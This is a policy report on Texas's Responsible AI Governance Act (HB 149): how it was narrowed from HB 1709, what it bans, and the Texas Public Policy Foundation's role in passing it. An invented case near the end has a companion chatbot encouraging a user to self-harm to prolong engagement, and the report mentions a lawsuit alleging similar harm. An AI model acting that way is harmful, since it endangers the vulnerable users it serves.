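# The Texas Public Policy Foundation and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149)

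## How a broad Texas AI bill was cut down and became law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is a state law governing how people may build and use artificial intelligence in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott signed it as House Bill 149 on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of AI uses when the person responsible intends the banned result, requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and creates a state program for testing new products. According to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Texas became the fourth state with an AI law that applies across industries, after California, Colorado and Utah. The name TRAIGA was first used for HB 1709, a much stricter bill that never advanced.

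The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a conservative nonprofit think tank in Austin, testified for HB 149 in both chambers. It had published its own AI proposals in November 2024. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) identifies David Dunmoyer as director of TPPF's technology campaign, Better Tech for Tomorrow. In *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149*, a TPPF press release from the day of the first House vote, Dunmoyer called the bill "the culmination of years of work" by its author, Representative Giovanni Capriglione.

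Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, wrote both bills and chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus. Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown who chaired the Senate Business and Commerce Committee, carried HB 149 in the Senate.

### HB 1709 and its opponents

Capriglione emailed an initial 41-page draft to stakeholders before the 2025 session, GovTech reported. He filed a revised version as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. Much of it came from Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*.

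Most of the duties in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". The bill listed thirteen areas for such decisions, including sentencing, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and voting. A system was a substantial factor only if its output was likely to change the outcome and outweighed every other factor.

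The duties fell mainly on two kinds of business. A developer makes an AI system that is available in Texas. A deployer puts one to use there, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with software it has bought. Both owed consumers "reasonable care" against foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and so did distributors. On top of that came the paperwork:

- Before handing over a system, the developer had to give the deployer a written "High-Risk Report" on its proper uses, known limitations, performance and training data.
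- The deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of any substantial modification.
- Both had to adopt a risk management policy and tell consumers, before or during any interaction, what the system was for and which factors it would use.

A consumer harmed by a high-risk system's decision could appeal it and demand an explanation. A ten-member council attached to the governor's office could adopt rules, including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". Fines ranged from $50,000 to $100,000 for most violations left uncorrected, and up to $200,000 for prohibited uses. Small businesses were exempt.

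Free-market groups had objected before Capriglione filed a bill. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, an open letter on the draft, 24 signers from groups such as Americans for Tax Reform, Americans for Prosperity and the Competitive Enterprise Institute told legislators that compliance costs would drive investment out of the state. They compared the draft to the laws of California and Colorado and recommended Utah's lighter approach. They also warned that it would favor "Big Tech" over small firms. That objection applied less to HB 1709 as filed because of the exemption.

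TPPF did not sign the letter and does not appear to have taken a public position on HB 1709, though it may have spoken to Capriglione in private. In November 2024, between the draft and the filing, he sat on a TPPF panel about AI policy. "It's hard to come up with a bill that everybody likes," he said there, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*.

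Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made the most detailed case against the filed bill on his blog, Hyperdimensional. He focused on disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Courts have long accepted disparate impact as a form of discrimination, so a duty of reasonable care would expose companies to liability for results they never intended. Ball added that the bill's paperwork depended on this theory, because if only deliberate discrimination counted, there would be little point in making companies write reports certifying that they did not intend to discriminate.

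Ball then gave the example of an employer that uses AI for seven hiring tasks, from drafting the job description to setting the salary. Ball thought each task would need its own assessment, and an employer that wrote none of them could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million. The example applies the text too broadly, since a program that schedules interviews hardly outweighs every other factor in a hiring decision. Software that filters out applicants fits the definition much better.

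Other critics wanted the states to stay out. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, quoted Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, who pointed out that federal and state antidiscrimination laws already cover AI, so HB 1709 would add a third layer. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology largely supported the bill but thought it too weak. The draft had covered systems that were merely a "contributing factor" in a decision. Scherer warned that under the narrower wording, a company could escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

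### What each version of HB 149 changed

On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed HB 149 under the old name. Pluribus News attributed the overhaul to criticism from business and free-market groups. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported that fellow Republicans had found the Colorado language too restrictive. Republicans held majorities in both chambers, so their complaint was probably the harder one to ignore.

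The main points in dispute fared as follows from one text to the next:

| | HB 1709 | March text | House committee (April) | Senate committee (May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on political viewpoint discrimination | No | Yes | Yes, reworded | No |
| Consumer's right to appeal and explanation | High-risk systems only | Any AI system | No | No |
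| Private lawsuits | No right to sue | No right to sue | Express bar | Express bar |
| Council | Ten members, can make rules | Ten members, no binding rules | Ten members, no binding rules | Seven members, no binding rules |

By far the largest cut came in March, when Capriglione filed *H.B. No. 149*. The new text dropped the high-risk category, along with the required reports, risk policies and impact assessments. It limited the bans on social scoring and biometric identification to government. Discrimination now required intent, which disparate impact alone could not prove. Ball's argument explains why the paperwork and the disparate impact theory were removed together. Capriglione also doubled the time for fixing a violation from 30 to 60 days and lowered the fine for an ordinary uncured violation to between $10,000 and $12,000. The council moved from the governor's office to the Texas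 Department of Information Resources (DIR) and lost its power to make rules.

However, the March text expanded the bill in two ways. HB 1709 had let consumers appeal only decisions by high-risk systems. With that category gone, the March text extended the right to any AI system's decision that harmed a person's "health, welfare, safety, or fundamental rights". It also added a ban on political viewpoint discrimination, which barred anyone from building or deploying AI that intentionally limited a person's expression because of political belief, and barred online services from using AI to block, demonetize or "de-boost" users over their political speech.

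The viewpoint ban drew immediate criticism. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Pluribus News that the Supreme Court had "more or less" rejected such rules on content moderation. In testimony on the March text, Americans for Prosperity (2025) welcomed the narrower focus on government but asked the committee to oppose the bill. It argued that the ban nearly made political viewpoint a protected class, at the expense of private companies' First Amendment rights.

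The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency rewrote the bill in early April and approved its substitute unanimously, according to the Texas Civil Justice League's notice *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*. The substitute removed the consumer's right to appeal. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, which compares the two versions clause by clause, lists this deletion but gives no reason for it. The substitute also removed a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices and exempted insurers from the discrimination clause.

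The same substitute added the express bar on private lawsuits. Capriglione's 2024 draft had included a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under a law, but he dropped it before filing HB 1709. HB 1709 and the March text didn't give consumers a right to sue, but because they didn't expressly rule one out, a plaintiff could have argued that the act implied it. The committee's substitute made the attorney general's authority exclusive, apart from follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies, and denied any private right of action for a violation of the chapter "or any other law".

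The House committee kept the viewpoint ban but worded it oddly. Its substitute, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), barred anyone from using AI on an online service to "block, ban, remove" or otherwise limit an individual, and no longer tied that prohibition to political speech. Read literally, it covered blocking a user for any reason. But the committee also exempted speech that violates a company's published terms of service. Since platforms write their own terms, the exemption could have allowed much of what the ban prohibited.

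The Senate Business and Commerce Committee reported its own version on 21 May, by 11 votes to 0. The Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025) replaced the viewpoint ban with a ban on AI systems built or deployed with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights. It cut the council to seven members, all from the public, and removed the two nonvoting seats that earlier versions had reserved for legislators. It also removed the word "investigate" from two of the council's duties toward technology companies, so the council could only "evaluate". It added a ban on chatbots that simulate sexual conduct while imitating a child, and a provision that treats banks as compliant with the discrimination clause if they follow banking law.

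The House may have made some of these changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025), a list of the bill's versions and amendments, shows that the House adopted two floor amendments by Capriglione on 22 and 23 April, after its committee had finished and before the Senate took up the bill. So either the full House or the Senate committee removed the viewpoint ban and the three council seats between 10 April and 21 May.

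On 23 May the Senate adopted three floor amendments by Schwertner. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, contains three additions to the committee's version. One excludes universities and hospital districts from the definition of "governmental entity". Another prevents courts from reading the constitutional-rights clause as a source of new rights. The third excuses a state agency from a duty in the act in any year for which the legislature has not appropriated money for that duty.

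### The votes and the governor's message

The House passed HB 149 on 23 April by 146 votes to 3. The Senate passed an amended version on 23 May by 31 to 0, and the House accepted the amendments on 30 May by 121 to 17.

All 150 House members appear in the April count, one as present but not voting. In May the bill had 25 fewer supporters. Fourteen more members voted no, one more was present but not voting, and ten were absent, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025). Absences late in a session may mean nothing, but the fourteen extra noes need explaining. Neither the certified record nor news coverage of the vote gives reasons for them. One guess is that some conservatives voted no because the bill had lost its viewpoint ban. Another is that the free-market campaign against the bill had gained support, since groups including the R Street Institute later asked Abbott for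 a veto.

Congress was also considering a federal budget bill that would impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. Every version of TRAIGA did much the same to Texas cities and counties through preemption, the overriding of a lower government's rules by a higher one. HB 1709 would have displaced local rules on high-risk AI, and HB 149 displaces local rules on AI of any kind.

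Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that Texas might have narrowed the bill partly to placate federal lawmakers, although he doubted that any version could survive the proposed federal moratorium as drafted. The timing weakens that explanation. Capriglione told the IAPP that he had filed the bill and done most of the work before Congress floated the moratorium, and the deepest cuts date from March. He opposed the moratorium, which he expected to produce "thousands of court cases".

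Abbott's message of 22 June, filed with the signed bill (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*, 2025), is mostly about this threat. It neither praises the bill nor describes what the law would do. Abbott noted that a state that defied the moratorium could lose substantial federal funds, but he approved the bill anyway, writing, "Because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say, I am signing". He said that if Congress did forbid enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect the state's federal funding. It is uncertain how far that instruction could have reached, because the attorney general, whom Texans elect separately, enforces HB 149.

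## What the law prohibits, permits and sets up

HB 149 covers a wide range of software but bans only a few uses of it. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a guide for companies by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, this definition probably includes grammar checkers and recommendation algorithms. The act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state, so it covers many companies based elsewhere.

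Few of these businesses have anything new to file or publish. Most of the rules apply only to people who intend a particular result, and the required intent varies:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Intent required |
|---|---|---|
| No encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Everyone | Intentional aim |
| No impairing constitutional rights | Everyone | Sole intent |
| No unlawful discrimination | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent |
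| No child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Everyone | Sole intent |
| No sexual chatbots that imitate a child | Everyone | Intent |
| No social scoring | Government | Intent to assign a score |
| No identifying people by certain biometric or online data | Government | Purpose of identifying a specific person |
| Telling people about AI | Government agencies and health care providers | None |
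| No commercial capture of biometric identifiers without consent | Everyone | None |

### Bans that apply to everyone

The ban on encouraging harm covers physical self-harm, harm to another person and criminal activity. Norton Rose Fulbright warned that "harm" could include financial harm, because the act lists harm to another person separately from crime.

Sole intent is much harder to prove than intent. According to *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a company may intend its AI to violate someone's constitutional rights as long as that is not its only reason for building or adopting the system. Wanting to make money would seem to count as another reason.

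The ban on abuse material and sexual deepfakes has the same gap. It would not cover the maker of a general-purpose image generator, who has other purposes, even if the maker knew that some customers were producing illegal images. Those customers would still be breaking the criminal law. The enacted text omits the House committee's instruction that courts consider a system's marketing materials or terms of use when deciding sole intent. The ban on chatbots that simulate sexual conduct while imitating a child requires only ordinary intent.

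The discrimination clause prohibits anyone from building or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a group that civil rights laws protect. Figures showing that a hiring program rejects more women than men would not prove a violation by themselves, though Norton Rose Fulbright thought the state could use them as evidence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted that a company could violate the clause without discriminating against anyone, because the intent itself is the violation. The exception for insurers also covers developers that supply them with AI.

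The act's discrimination clause probably protects a rejected job applicant. The act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, but the clause protects classes of people and does not mention consumers. Two law firms, Shook, Hardy & Bacon and Greenberg Traurig (in *TRAIGA*), therefore went too far in concluding that the act does not cover employment. A rejected applicant may still have trouble using the clause, because the act provides a complaint form only for consumers.

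### Limits on government and the duty to disclose

State and local bodies may not use AI to give people a social score based on their behavior or personal characteristics if the score could lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, treatment out of proportion to the behavior, or a violation of legal rights. A city would break this rule if it used AI to rate residents' social media posts and then moved those with low ratings down the waiting list for housing.

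The limit on biometric identification is harder to interpret. A government body may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or by gathering images from the internet or other public sources, without the person's consent "if the gathering would infringe on any right of the individual". Shook, Hardy & Bacon applied the conditions about consent and infringement only to gathering public images, which would ban identifying people from biometric data outright. Greenberg Traurig thought consent would make that use of biometric data lawful too.

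On either reading, the definition of biometric data excludes photographs, videos and any data generated from them. The ban therefore seems not to cover police who compare a frame from their own security camera with a database of driver's license photos, although many people who worry about facial recognition have this kind of use in mind.

A government agency that offers an AI system for consumers to interact with must tell them that it is AI, before or during the interaction, even when this would be obvious. The notice must be conspicuous, in plain language and free of "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users' choices. The agency can give the notice through a link to a separate web page, and doesn't need the person's consent to continue. Tony Sauerhoff, DIR's executive director, said that the department had published a standard notice that satisfies the requirement, according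 to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The act puts no similar duty on private companies in general, so a bank, for example, doesn't have to tell customers that its chatbot is AI.

Anyone who provides a health care service or treatment must tell the patient, or the patient's representative, if AI is used in it. The notice is due by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Intent doesn't matter, so a clinic that forgot to give the notice would break the law. Norton Rose Fulbright read the duty as covering private providers. It also doubted that a form telling every patient that AI "may" be used would be enough, since the duty concerns AI that the provider actually uses.

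### The change to the biometric consent law

Texas already regulated the commercial use of biometric identifiers, meaning fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and records of hand or face geometry. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* prohibits capturing one for a commercial purpose without first informing the person and getting their consent. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*.

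HB 149 tightens this law by specifying that a picture of someone online does not count as consent unless that person made it public. It also loosens the law for AI developers, who no longer need consent to train a system on biometric identifiers unless someone uses the system to identify specific individuals. So a company can train an image generator on millions of faces without asking anyone, but it still needs consent to train an app that identifies strangers on the street. The bill also exempts AI used for security or for preventing fraud and other illegal activity. If a company collects identifiers for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the old law's penalties and its rules on storing and destroying data apply.

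A clause in the section on government identification makes any violation of the biometric law a violation of HB 149 as well. Because the biometric law applies to private companies, a business that captures customers' faceprints without consent could face penalties under both laws, and the state would not have to prove that the business intended harm.

### From complaint to lawsuit

The attorney general enforces the rules in five steps:

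1. A consumer submits a complaint through the attorney general's website. The act set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for posting the form.
2. The attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, a written order for information before any lawsuit.
3. On concluding that someone has violated the act, the attorney general must notify that person in writing and identify the provisions.
4. The recipient then has 60 days, the cure period, to fix the violation and submit a written statement. The statement must confirm the fix, provide supporting documents and confirm any policy changes needed to prevent further violations.
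5. If the recipient fails to do this, the attorney general may sue for penalties, a court order against further violations, and costs.

Complaints about AI go through a general privacy form, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, pointed out that the attorney general can issue a demand after a single complaint, without a sworn statement or a showing of probable cause. They imagined a Texas company that offers a language model built by a firm in another state. If one Texan complained that the model censored speech in violation of the First Amendment, the attorney general could demand documents from both companies. The complaint would probably fail, because the First Amendment restrains government and not private businesses, but both companies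 would still have had to respond to the demand.

The attorney general may ask for "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards, along with the type of training data, performance measures, known limitations and any other relevant documents "reasonably necessary" to the investigation. Much of this resembles the High-Risk Report that HB 1709 would have required from developers in advance. Under HB 149, a company has to hand over the information only if someone complains, though Shook, Hardy & Bacon found it unclear whether the attorney general could issue a demand without a complaint.

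Sixty days may be too short for a company that bought its AI system and cannot alter it. Norton Rose Fulbright suggested that, for such a company, the notice would effectively be an order to stop using the system.

The penalties depend on whether the court thinks the violation was fixable:

- A curable violation costs $10,000 to $12,000, as does breaking a promise made in the written statement.
- An uncurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000.
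- A continued violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

The act doesn't define "curable" or "uncurable", although the lowest penalty for an uncurable violation is almost seven times the highest for a curable one. Norton Rose Fulbright thought the difference might depend on how serious the violation was or how long a fix would take. If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends it, a state licensing agency may also suspend or revoke the violator's license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

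It is also uncertain how courts would count violations. Capriglione told the IAPP that if an insurer's AI tool wrongly refused coverage to 5,000 homeowners, the insurer could be liable for each refusal. Penalties would total $50 million to $60 million if the violations were curable, and $400 million to $1 billion if they were not. But the act's bans apply to developing, deploying or distributing a system, so a court might treat the whole episode as one violation. The example also fits the act badly, because insurers are exempt from the discrimination clause if other insurance laws on unfair practices apply to them, and mistaken refusals do not show intent.

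### Defenses

A defendant is not liable if somebody else used its AI system in a prohibited way. This protects developers from much of what their customers do.

A defendant also avoids liability by discovering the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
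- by following state agencies' guidelines
- through an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk.

The act names one such framework, the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Under the statute, compliance with the framework is only a condition attached to internal review, so a company that follows NIST's advice but never finds its own violation gets no protection from this clause. The Texas Legislature interpreted it the same way in its analysis of the House committee's version, which contained the same defense. Greenberg Traurig described compliance as a defense in its own right, as did Ferraro and Saber.

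It is hard to see how a company could "discover" something it did on purpose, unless an employee had acted without management's knowledge. The defense is more useful for the disclosure and biometric rules, which a company can break by accident. Norton Rose Fulbright noted that the act sets no deadline for correcting a violation discovered this way. Read literally, "feedback" could include even an email complaint from the victim, which would let almost any defendant escape liability. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning.

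The act also presumes, unless the state proves otherwise, that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". Nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, but HB 1709 did, so the presumption is probably left over from that bill. The attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

### An invented case: a chatbot and self-harm

Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, sells a companion chatbot in Texas. A woman complains to the attorney general that the chatbot encouraged her brother to hurt himself, and the company's records confirm that it did.

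The conversations alone would not prove a violation. The state would have to show that Larkspur developed or deployed the chatbot "in a manner that intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm. If emails showed that engineers knew of the problem and released the product anyway to meet a deadline, that would be reckless, but it probably wouldn't meet the intent standard, because they weren't aiming to encourage self-harm.

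A written instruction for the chatbot to encourage users who talked about self-harm, so that they would keep chatting, would be much stronger evidence. Larkspur might reply that it only wanted longer conversations. A commercial motive as well would be no defense, because this ban does not require sole intent. Larkspur could also argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech, because the act bars courts from reading it as imposing requirements that adversely affect free speech.

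Norton Rose Fulbright said it was unclear how courts would determine a company's "aim", and advised companies to put theirs in writing. This is sensible advice for honest companies, but a written policy doesn't show that a company is honest. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Attorney General Ken Paxton made a similar allegation about suicide when he sued OpenAI in October 2026. He brought that case under consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

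Suppose the attorney general finds the written instruction and sends Larkspur a notice on 1 March. If Larkspur removes the instruction, changes its policies and submits its statement before 30 April, the attorney general cannot sue under the act, and the company pays nothing even though a user was hurt. The attorney general's best argument would be that the violation cannot be cured because it injured someone.

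Now suppose that Larkspur ignores the notice, and the violation continues for 30 days after the cure period. The daily penalties come to between $60,000 (30 × $2,000) and $1.2 million (30 × $40,000). With the penalty for a single violation added, the totals are:

| | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Curable violation | $70,000 | $1,212,000 |
| Uncurable violation | $140,000 | $1,400,000 |

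These figures assume that the court adds the daily penalty to the basic one and starts counting days only when the cure period ends. The act settles neither point. If the 60-day cure period also counted, the daily penalties alone would total between $180,000 and $3.6 million. All the money would go to the state, and the injured man could not sue under the act.

### The sandbox

HB 149 also sets up a regulatory sandbox, in which approved participants can test AI systems for a limited time without a license or other authorization that state law would normally require. This would matter most in licensed fields such as medicine and finance.

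The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires an applicant who wants to test an AI system to get approval from DIR and from any agency that would normally regulate the business. The House committee's version had required only DIR's approval. The application must describe the system and its intended use, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, include a plan for limiting harm, and prove compliance with federal AI law. A test can last up to 36 months unless DIR extends it for good cause.

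During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish a participant for breaking a rule that the program has waived. The participant must report every quarter on the system's performance, its handling of risks, and user feedback. DIR keeps trade secrets confidential but must report to the legislature each year on the program's results. The council or a regulating agency can recommend removing a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public or violates a law that still applies.

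The sandbox program cannot waive HB 149's own bans and disclosure duties, which is why Ferraro and Saber called it "only a shallow safe harbor". Shook, Hardy & Bacon added that participants must still follow federal law and could face private lawsuits under other Texas laws. The program is for private companies, and DIR runs a separate sandbox for state agencies under Senate Bill 1964.

### The council and the duties of state agencies

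The governor appoints three of the Texas AI Council's seven members and picks the chair. The lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House each appoint two members. Members serve four-year terms and must be Texas residents with expertise in a field such as AI, data privacy, ethics or public policy.

The council studies the state's AI rules, identifies laws that hold back innovation, recommends legislative changes, and trains state and local government staff. It also evaluates whether technology companies use AI "to censor competitors or users", which addresses some of the concern behind the abandoned ban on political viewpoint discrimination. But it cannot issue binding rules or guidance, or override a state agency.

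State agencies must include AI systems in the technology inventories they already prepare, and DIR must collect information on how each agency uses AI or is considering using it. DIR has added questions about AI to its 2026 technology review, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The commission that periodically decides whether an agency should continue to exist must now also consider that agency's use of AI.

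Section 9, which the Senate added late, lets state agencies skip many of these duties if they are unfunded. An agency that does so must report it to the Legislative Budget Board, which helps prepare the state budget, and estimate what compliance would cost. Section 9 does not excuse cities or counties, and it does not lift the bans on social scoring and biometric identification, because obeying a ban requires no action. It could excuse a state agency from telling people that they are talking to a machine. It could also apply to the attorney general's complaint form. Without complaints, the attorney general might have no power under the act to demand information from companies.

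## TPPF's case for the bill and its proposals in the text

TPPF was one of the few organizations that testified for HB 149. At the House committee hearing on 26 March 2025, the three people who spoke in favor were a man representing himself, a representative of the advocacy group Cicero Action, and Dunmoyer, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025). The Texas Association of Business and TechNet, a technology trade group, testified without taking a side. Both groups were neutral again at the Senate hearing on 1 May, where the only favorable speakers were Dunmoyer and Dominic Cruciani, a Houston lawyer, according to that day's *Witness List* (2025).

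Cruciani registered as representing only himself, but TPPF promoted his testimony. TPPF's *Houston LLC Chair Dominic Cruciani Testifies in Support of HB 149* quotes him as saying the bill "installs a new sheriff in this digital town". Later that month, Dunmoyer called the attorney general "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town" in an interview with The Texas Tribune, which disclosed that TPPF had given it money. The similar wording suggests that the two men coordinated, so TPPF may have been behind all the favorable testimony that senators heard in person.

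### Dunmoyer's argument

TPPF wanted Texas to set AI policy early. Whiting and Dunmoyer (2024) argued in *Promise and Peril*, the foundation's paper of AI proposals, that legislators had acted too late on social media, smart devices and biometrics, after companies had harmed consumers and their growth had made new rules harder to pass. Dunmoyer told the Tribune that HB 149 was about "getting AI policy right before the whole horse is out of the barn".

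Whiting, the technology campaign's policy director, and Dunmoyer preferred one act with one enforcer. In response to the common argument that existing laws already apply to AI, they doubted that those laws cover everything. Even if they did, they wrote, the result would be a patchwork of state and federal rules with different enforcers and penalties.

Lawmakers who act early may burden useful products to prevent harms that never arrive. TPPF's answer was to prohibit a few plainly bad uses and otherwise leave developers alone. A Texas company with no interest in the prohibited uses could build its product without asking for permission. TPPF contrasted this approach with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' safety before training them. TPPF considered that bill's standard impossible to meet because no developer could guarantee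 that a model had no hazardous capabilities.

Dunmoyer also defended the bill's treatment of companies that break the rules, telling the Tribune that it "seeks an environment of compliance rather than punishment" and protects businesses from "a litigious hellscape". Whiting and Dunmoyer had argued in their paper that if companies can correct their mistakes before the state sues, the attorney general can concentrate on the worst offenders. They feared that private lawsuits would clog the courts and undo decades of work to limit litigation in Texas.

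The last part of TPPF's argument is economic. Texas Scorecard reported that Dunmoyer told senators other states had "moved fast and broke things legislatively" and were losing businesses as a result. In TPPF's press release on the bill's passage in the House, he said more AI businesses were moving to Texas than to any other state, but he gave no figures. The claim is also weak support for HB 149, since those businesses chose Texas before it had such a law.

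These arguments make a good case for preferring HB 149 to HB 1709 or a law like Colorado's, but a weaker one for passing HB 149 at all. For example, the bar on private lawsuits mainly protects companies from suits under HB 149 itself, which no one could bring if the act didn't exist. Dunmoyer said that the bill gave the industry "what the industry has asked for". The two main trade groups nevertheless declined to endorse it at either hearing, though they may have liked most of it.

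Dunmoyer's claim that the bill focuses on outcomes is only partly right. The attorney general acts only after a problem appears, but most of the bans require intent, so an unintended disaster would usually violate none of them. In *Promise and Peril*, Whiting and Dunmoyer cited the AI company Anthropic's suggestion about SB 1047 that developers should write their own safety protocols and be liable for any catastrophes they cause. HB 149 lets developers write their own protocols but doesn't impose that liability.

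TPPF does not appear to have published a statement after the legislature gave final approval on 30 May or after Abbott signed the bill. Dunmoyer's Tribune interview appeared after the Senate approved the final wording, so he was probably content with the wording.

### The memo to Congress

While Congress considered its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, TPPF asked it to spare Texas. In a two-page memo from May 2025, *state AI policy preemption*, TPPF agreed with the moratorium's supporters that states like California and Colorado were overburdening the industry with regulation and helping China. But the moratorium as drafted would also have blocked two Texas bills that TPPF supported, HB 149 and SB 1964, the latter on AI in government. TPPF analyst Greyson Gee had testified for SB 1964 on 7 May, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025).

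TPPF recommended "a more tailored approach" that would preserve laws in states trying to follow the Trump administration's AI agenda, but it did not propose any wording. Whether a state is following a president's agenda is a political judgment, so a court would need a clearer standard. Congress could have let states punish specified uses of AI but not require tests or reports before a product's release, a rule HB 149 would easily satisfy.

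TPPF's main example of overreach, California's SB 1047, was a poor argument for a moratorium because the governor had already vetoed the bill in 2024. Colorado's act had become law, but TPPF mentioned that state only in passing.

The memo's description of the Texas bills is unreliable. According to TPPF, they prohibit AI developed "with the sole intent to create CSAM, social scoring, surveillance" and other violations of constitutional rights and civil liberties. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) The enacted text of HB 149 differs in several ways:

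- It requires sole intent for only two of its bans.
- It bans social scoring only by government. A private company could rate Texans on their social media posts and sell the scores to landlords without breaking that rule.
- It contains no general ban on surveillance, only the limit on how government bodies identify people.

TPPF also left out the bans on intentional discrimination and on encouraging self-harm, which apply to private companies and do not require sole intent. A congressional aide who relied on the memo would have thought HB 149 was stricter on private scoring and surveillance than it is, and more lenient on companies in other respects. Summarizing two bills at once may have caused some of the confusion.

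TPPF presented the Texas AI Council as "DOGE-inspired", a reference to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Only two of the council's eleven purposes in the enacted text concern government efficiency. The others include studying ethics, regulation and the power of technology companies.

### *Promise and Peril* beside the enacted text

Six months before the memo, Whiting and Dunmoyer had proposed a much stricter law. They wanted Texas to put "guardrails around general purpose AI and high-risk use cases" and to prohibit unacceptable uses. They borrowed the risk categories in the Colorado and European Union laws, though they said they were not endorsing those laws.

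The proposed duties for high-risk systems are much like those in HB 1709. Developers would tell deployers what a system is for. Deployers would adopt a risk management policy, conduct impact assessments, notify consumers and let them appeal.

HB 149 contains the parts of their plan that limit enforcement and leaves out most of the parts that would protect consumers in advance:

| Whiting and Dunmoyer's proposal | Enacted text of HB 149 | Match |
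|---|---|---|
| State law overrides local AI rules | Yes | Full |
| Attorney general enforces, with no private lawsuits | Yes, with a limited role for licensing agencies | Full |
| Chance to cure a violation | 60 days | Full |
| System for complaints | Online form run by the attorney general | Full |
| Notice whenever a person interacts with AI | Government agencies and health care providers only | Partial |
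| Presumption of compliance for companies that follow recognized standards | Presumption of reasonable care for every defendant | Partial |
| Bans on unacceptable uses | Some of them, often for government only | Partial |
| Impact assessments | No | None |
| Third-party audits | No | None |
| Rights over personal data used to train AI | No | None |
| Appeal to a human | No | None |

Some of the proposals counted as full matches correspond only loosely to the bill. Whiting and Dunmoyer proposed an independent complaint system to help decide what auditors should examine first, but no auditors use the complaints submitted through the attorney general's form. They also wanted the state to enforce the law through its existing rules on deceptive trade practices, whereas HB 149 sets its own penalties.

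TPPF's proposals on disclosure differ widely from the bill's text. "Texans deserve to know when they are interacting with AI, full stop," TPPF wrote. It considered asking for the person's consent better still, and building systems that can explain themselves best of all.

The legislature made the presumption more generous to business than TPPF had suggested. Whiting and Dunmoyer would have made it conditional on following standards from a body such as NIST or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. HB 149 does not include that condition.

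Their list of uses that "should never be allowed" included social credit scores, untargeted facial recognition, biometric categorization, child sexual abuse material, and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. They did not limit any of these bans to government. HB 149 has no specific rule on emotion recognition or biometric categorization. HB 1709 was closer to the list. According to Texas Scorecard, it would have restricted systems that infer emotions without consent or infer sensitive attributes.

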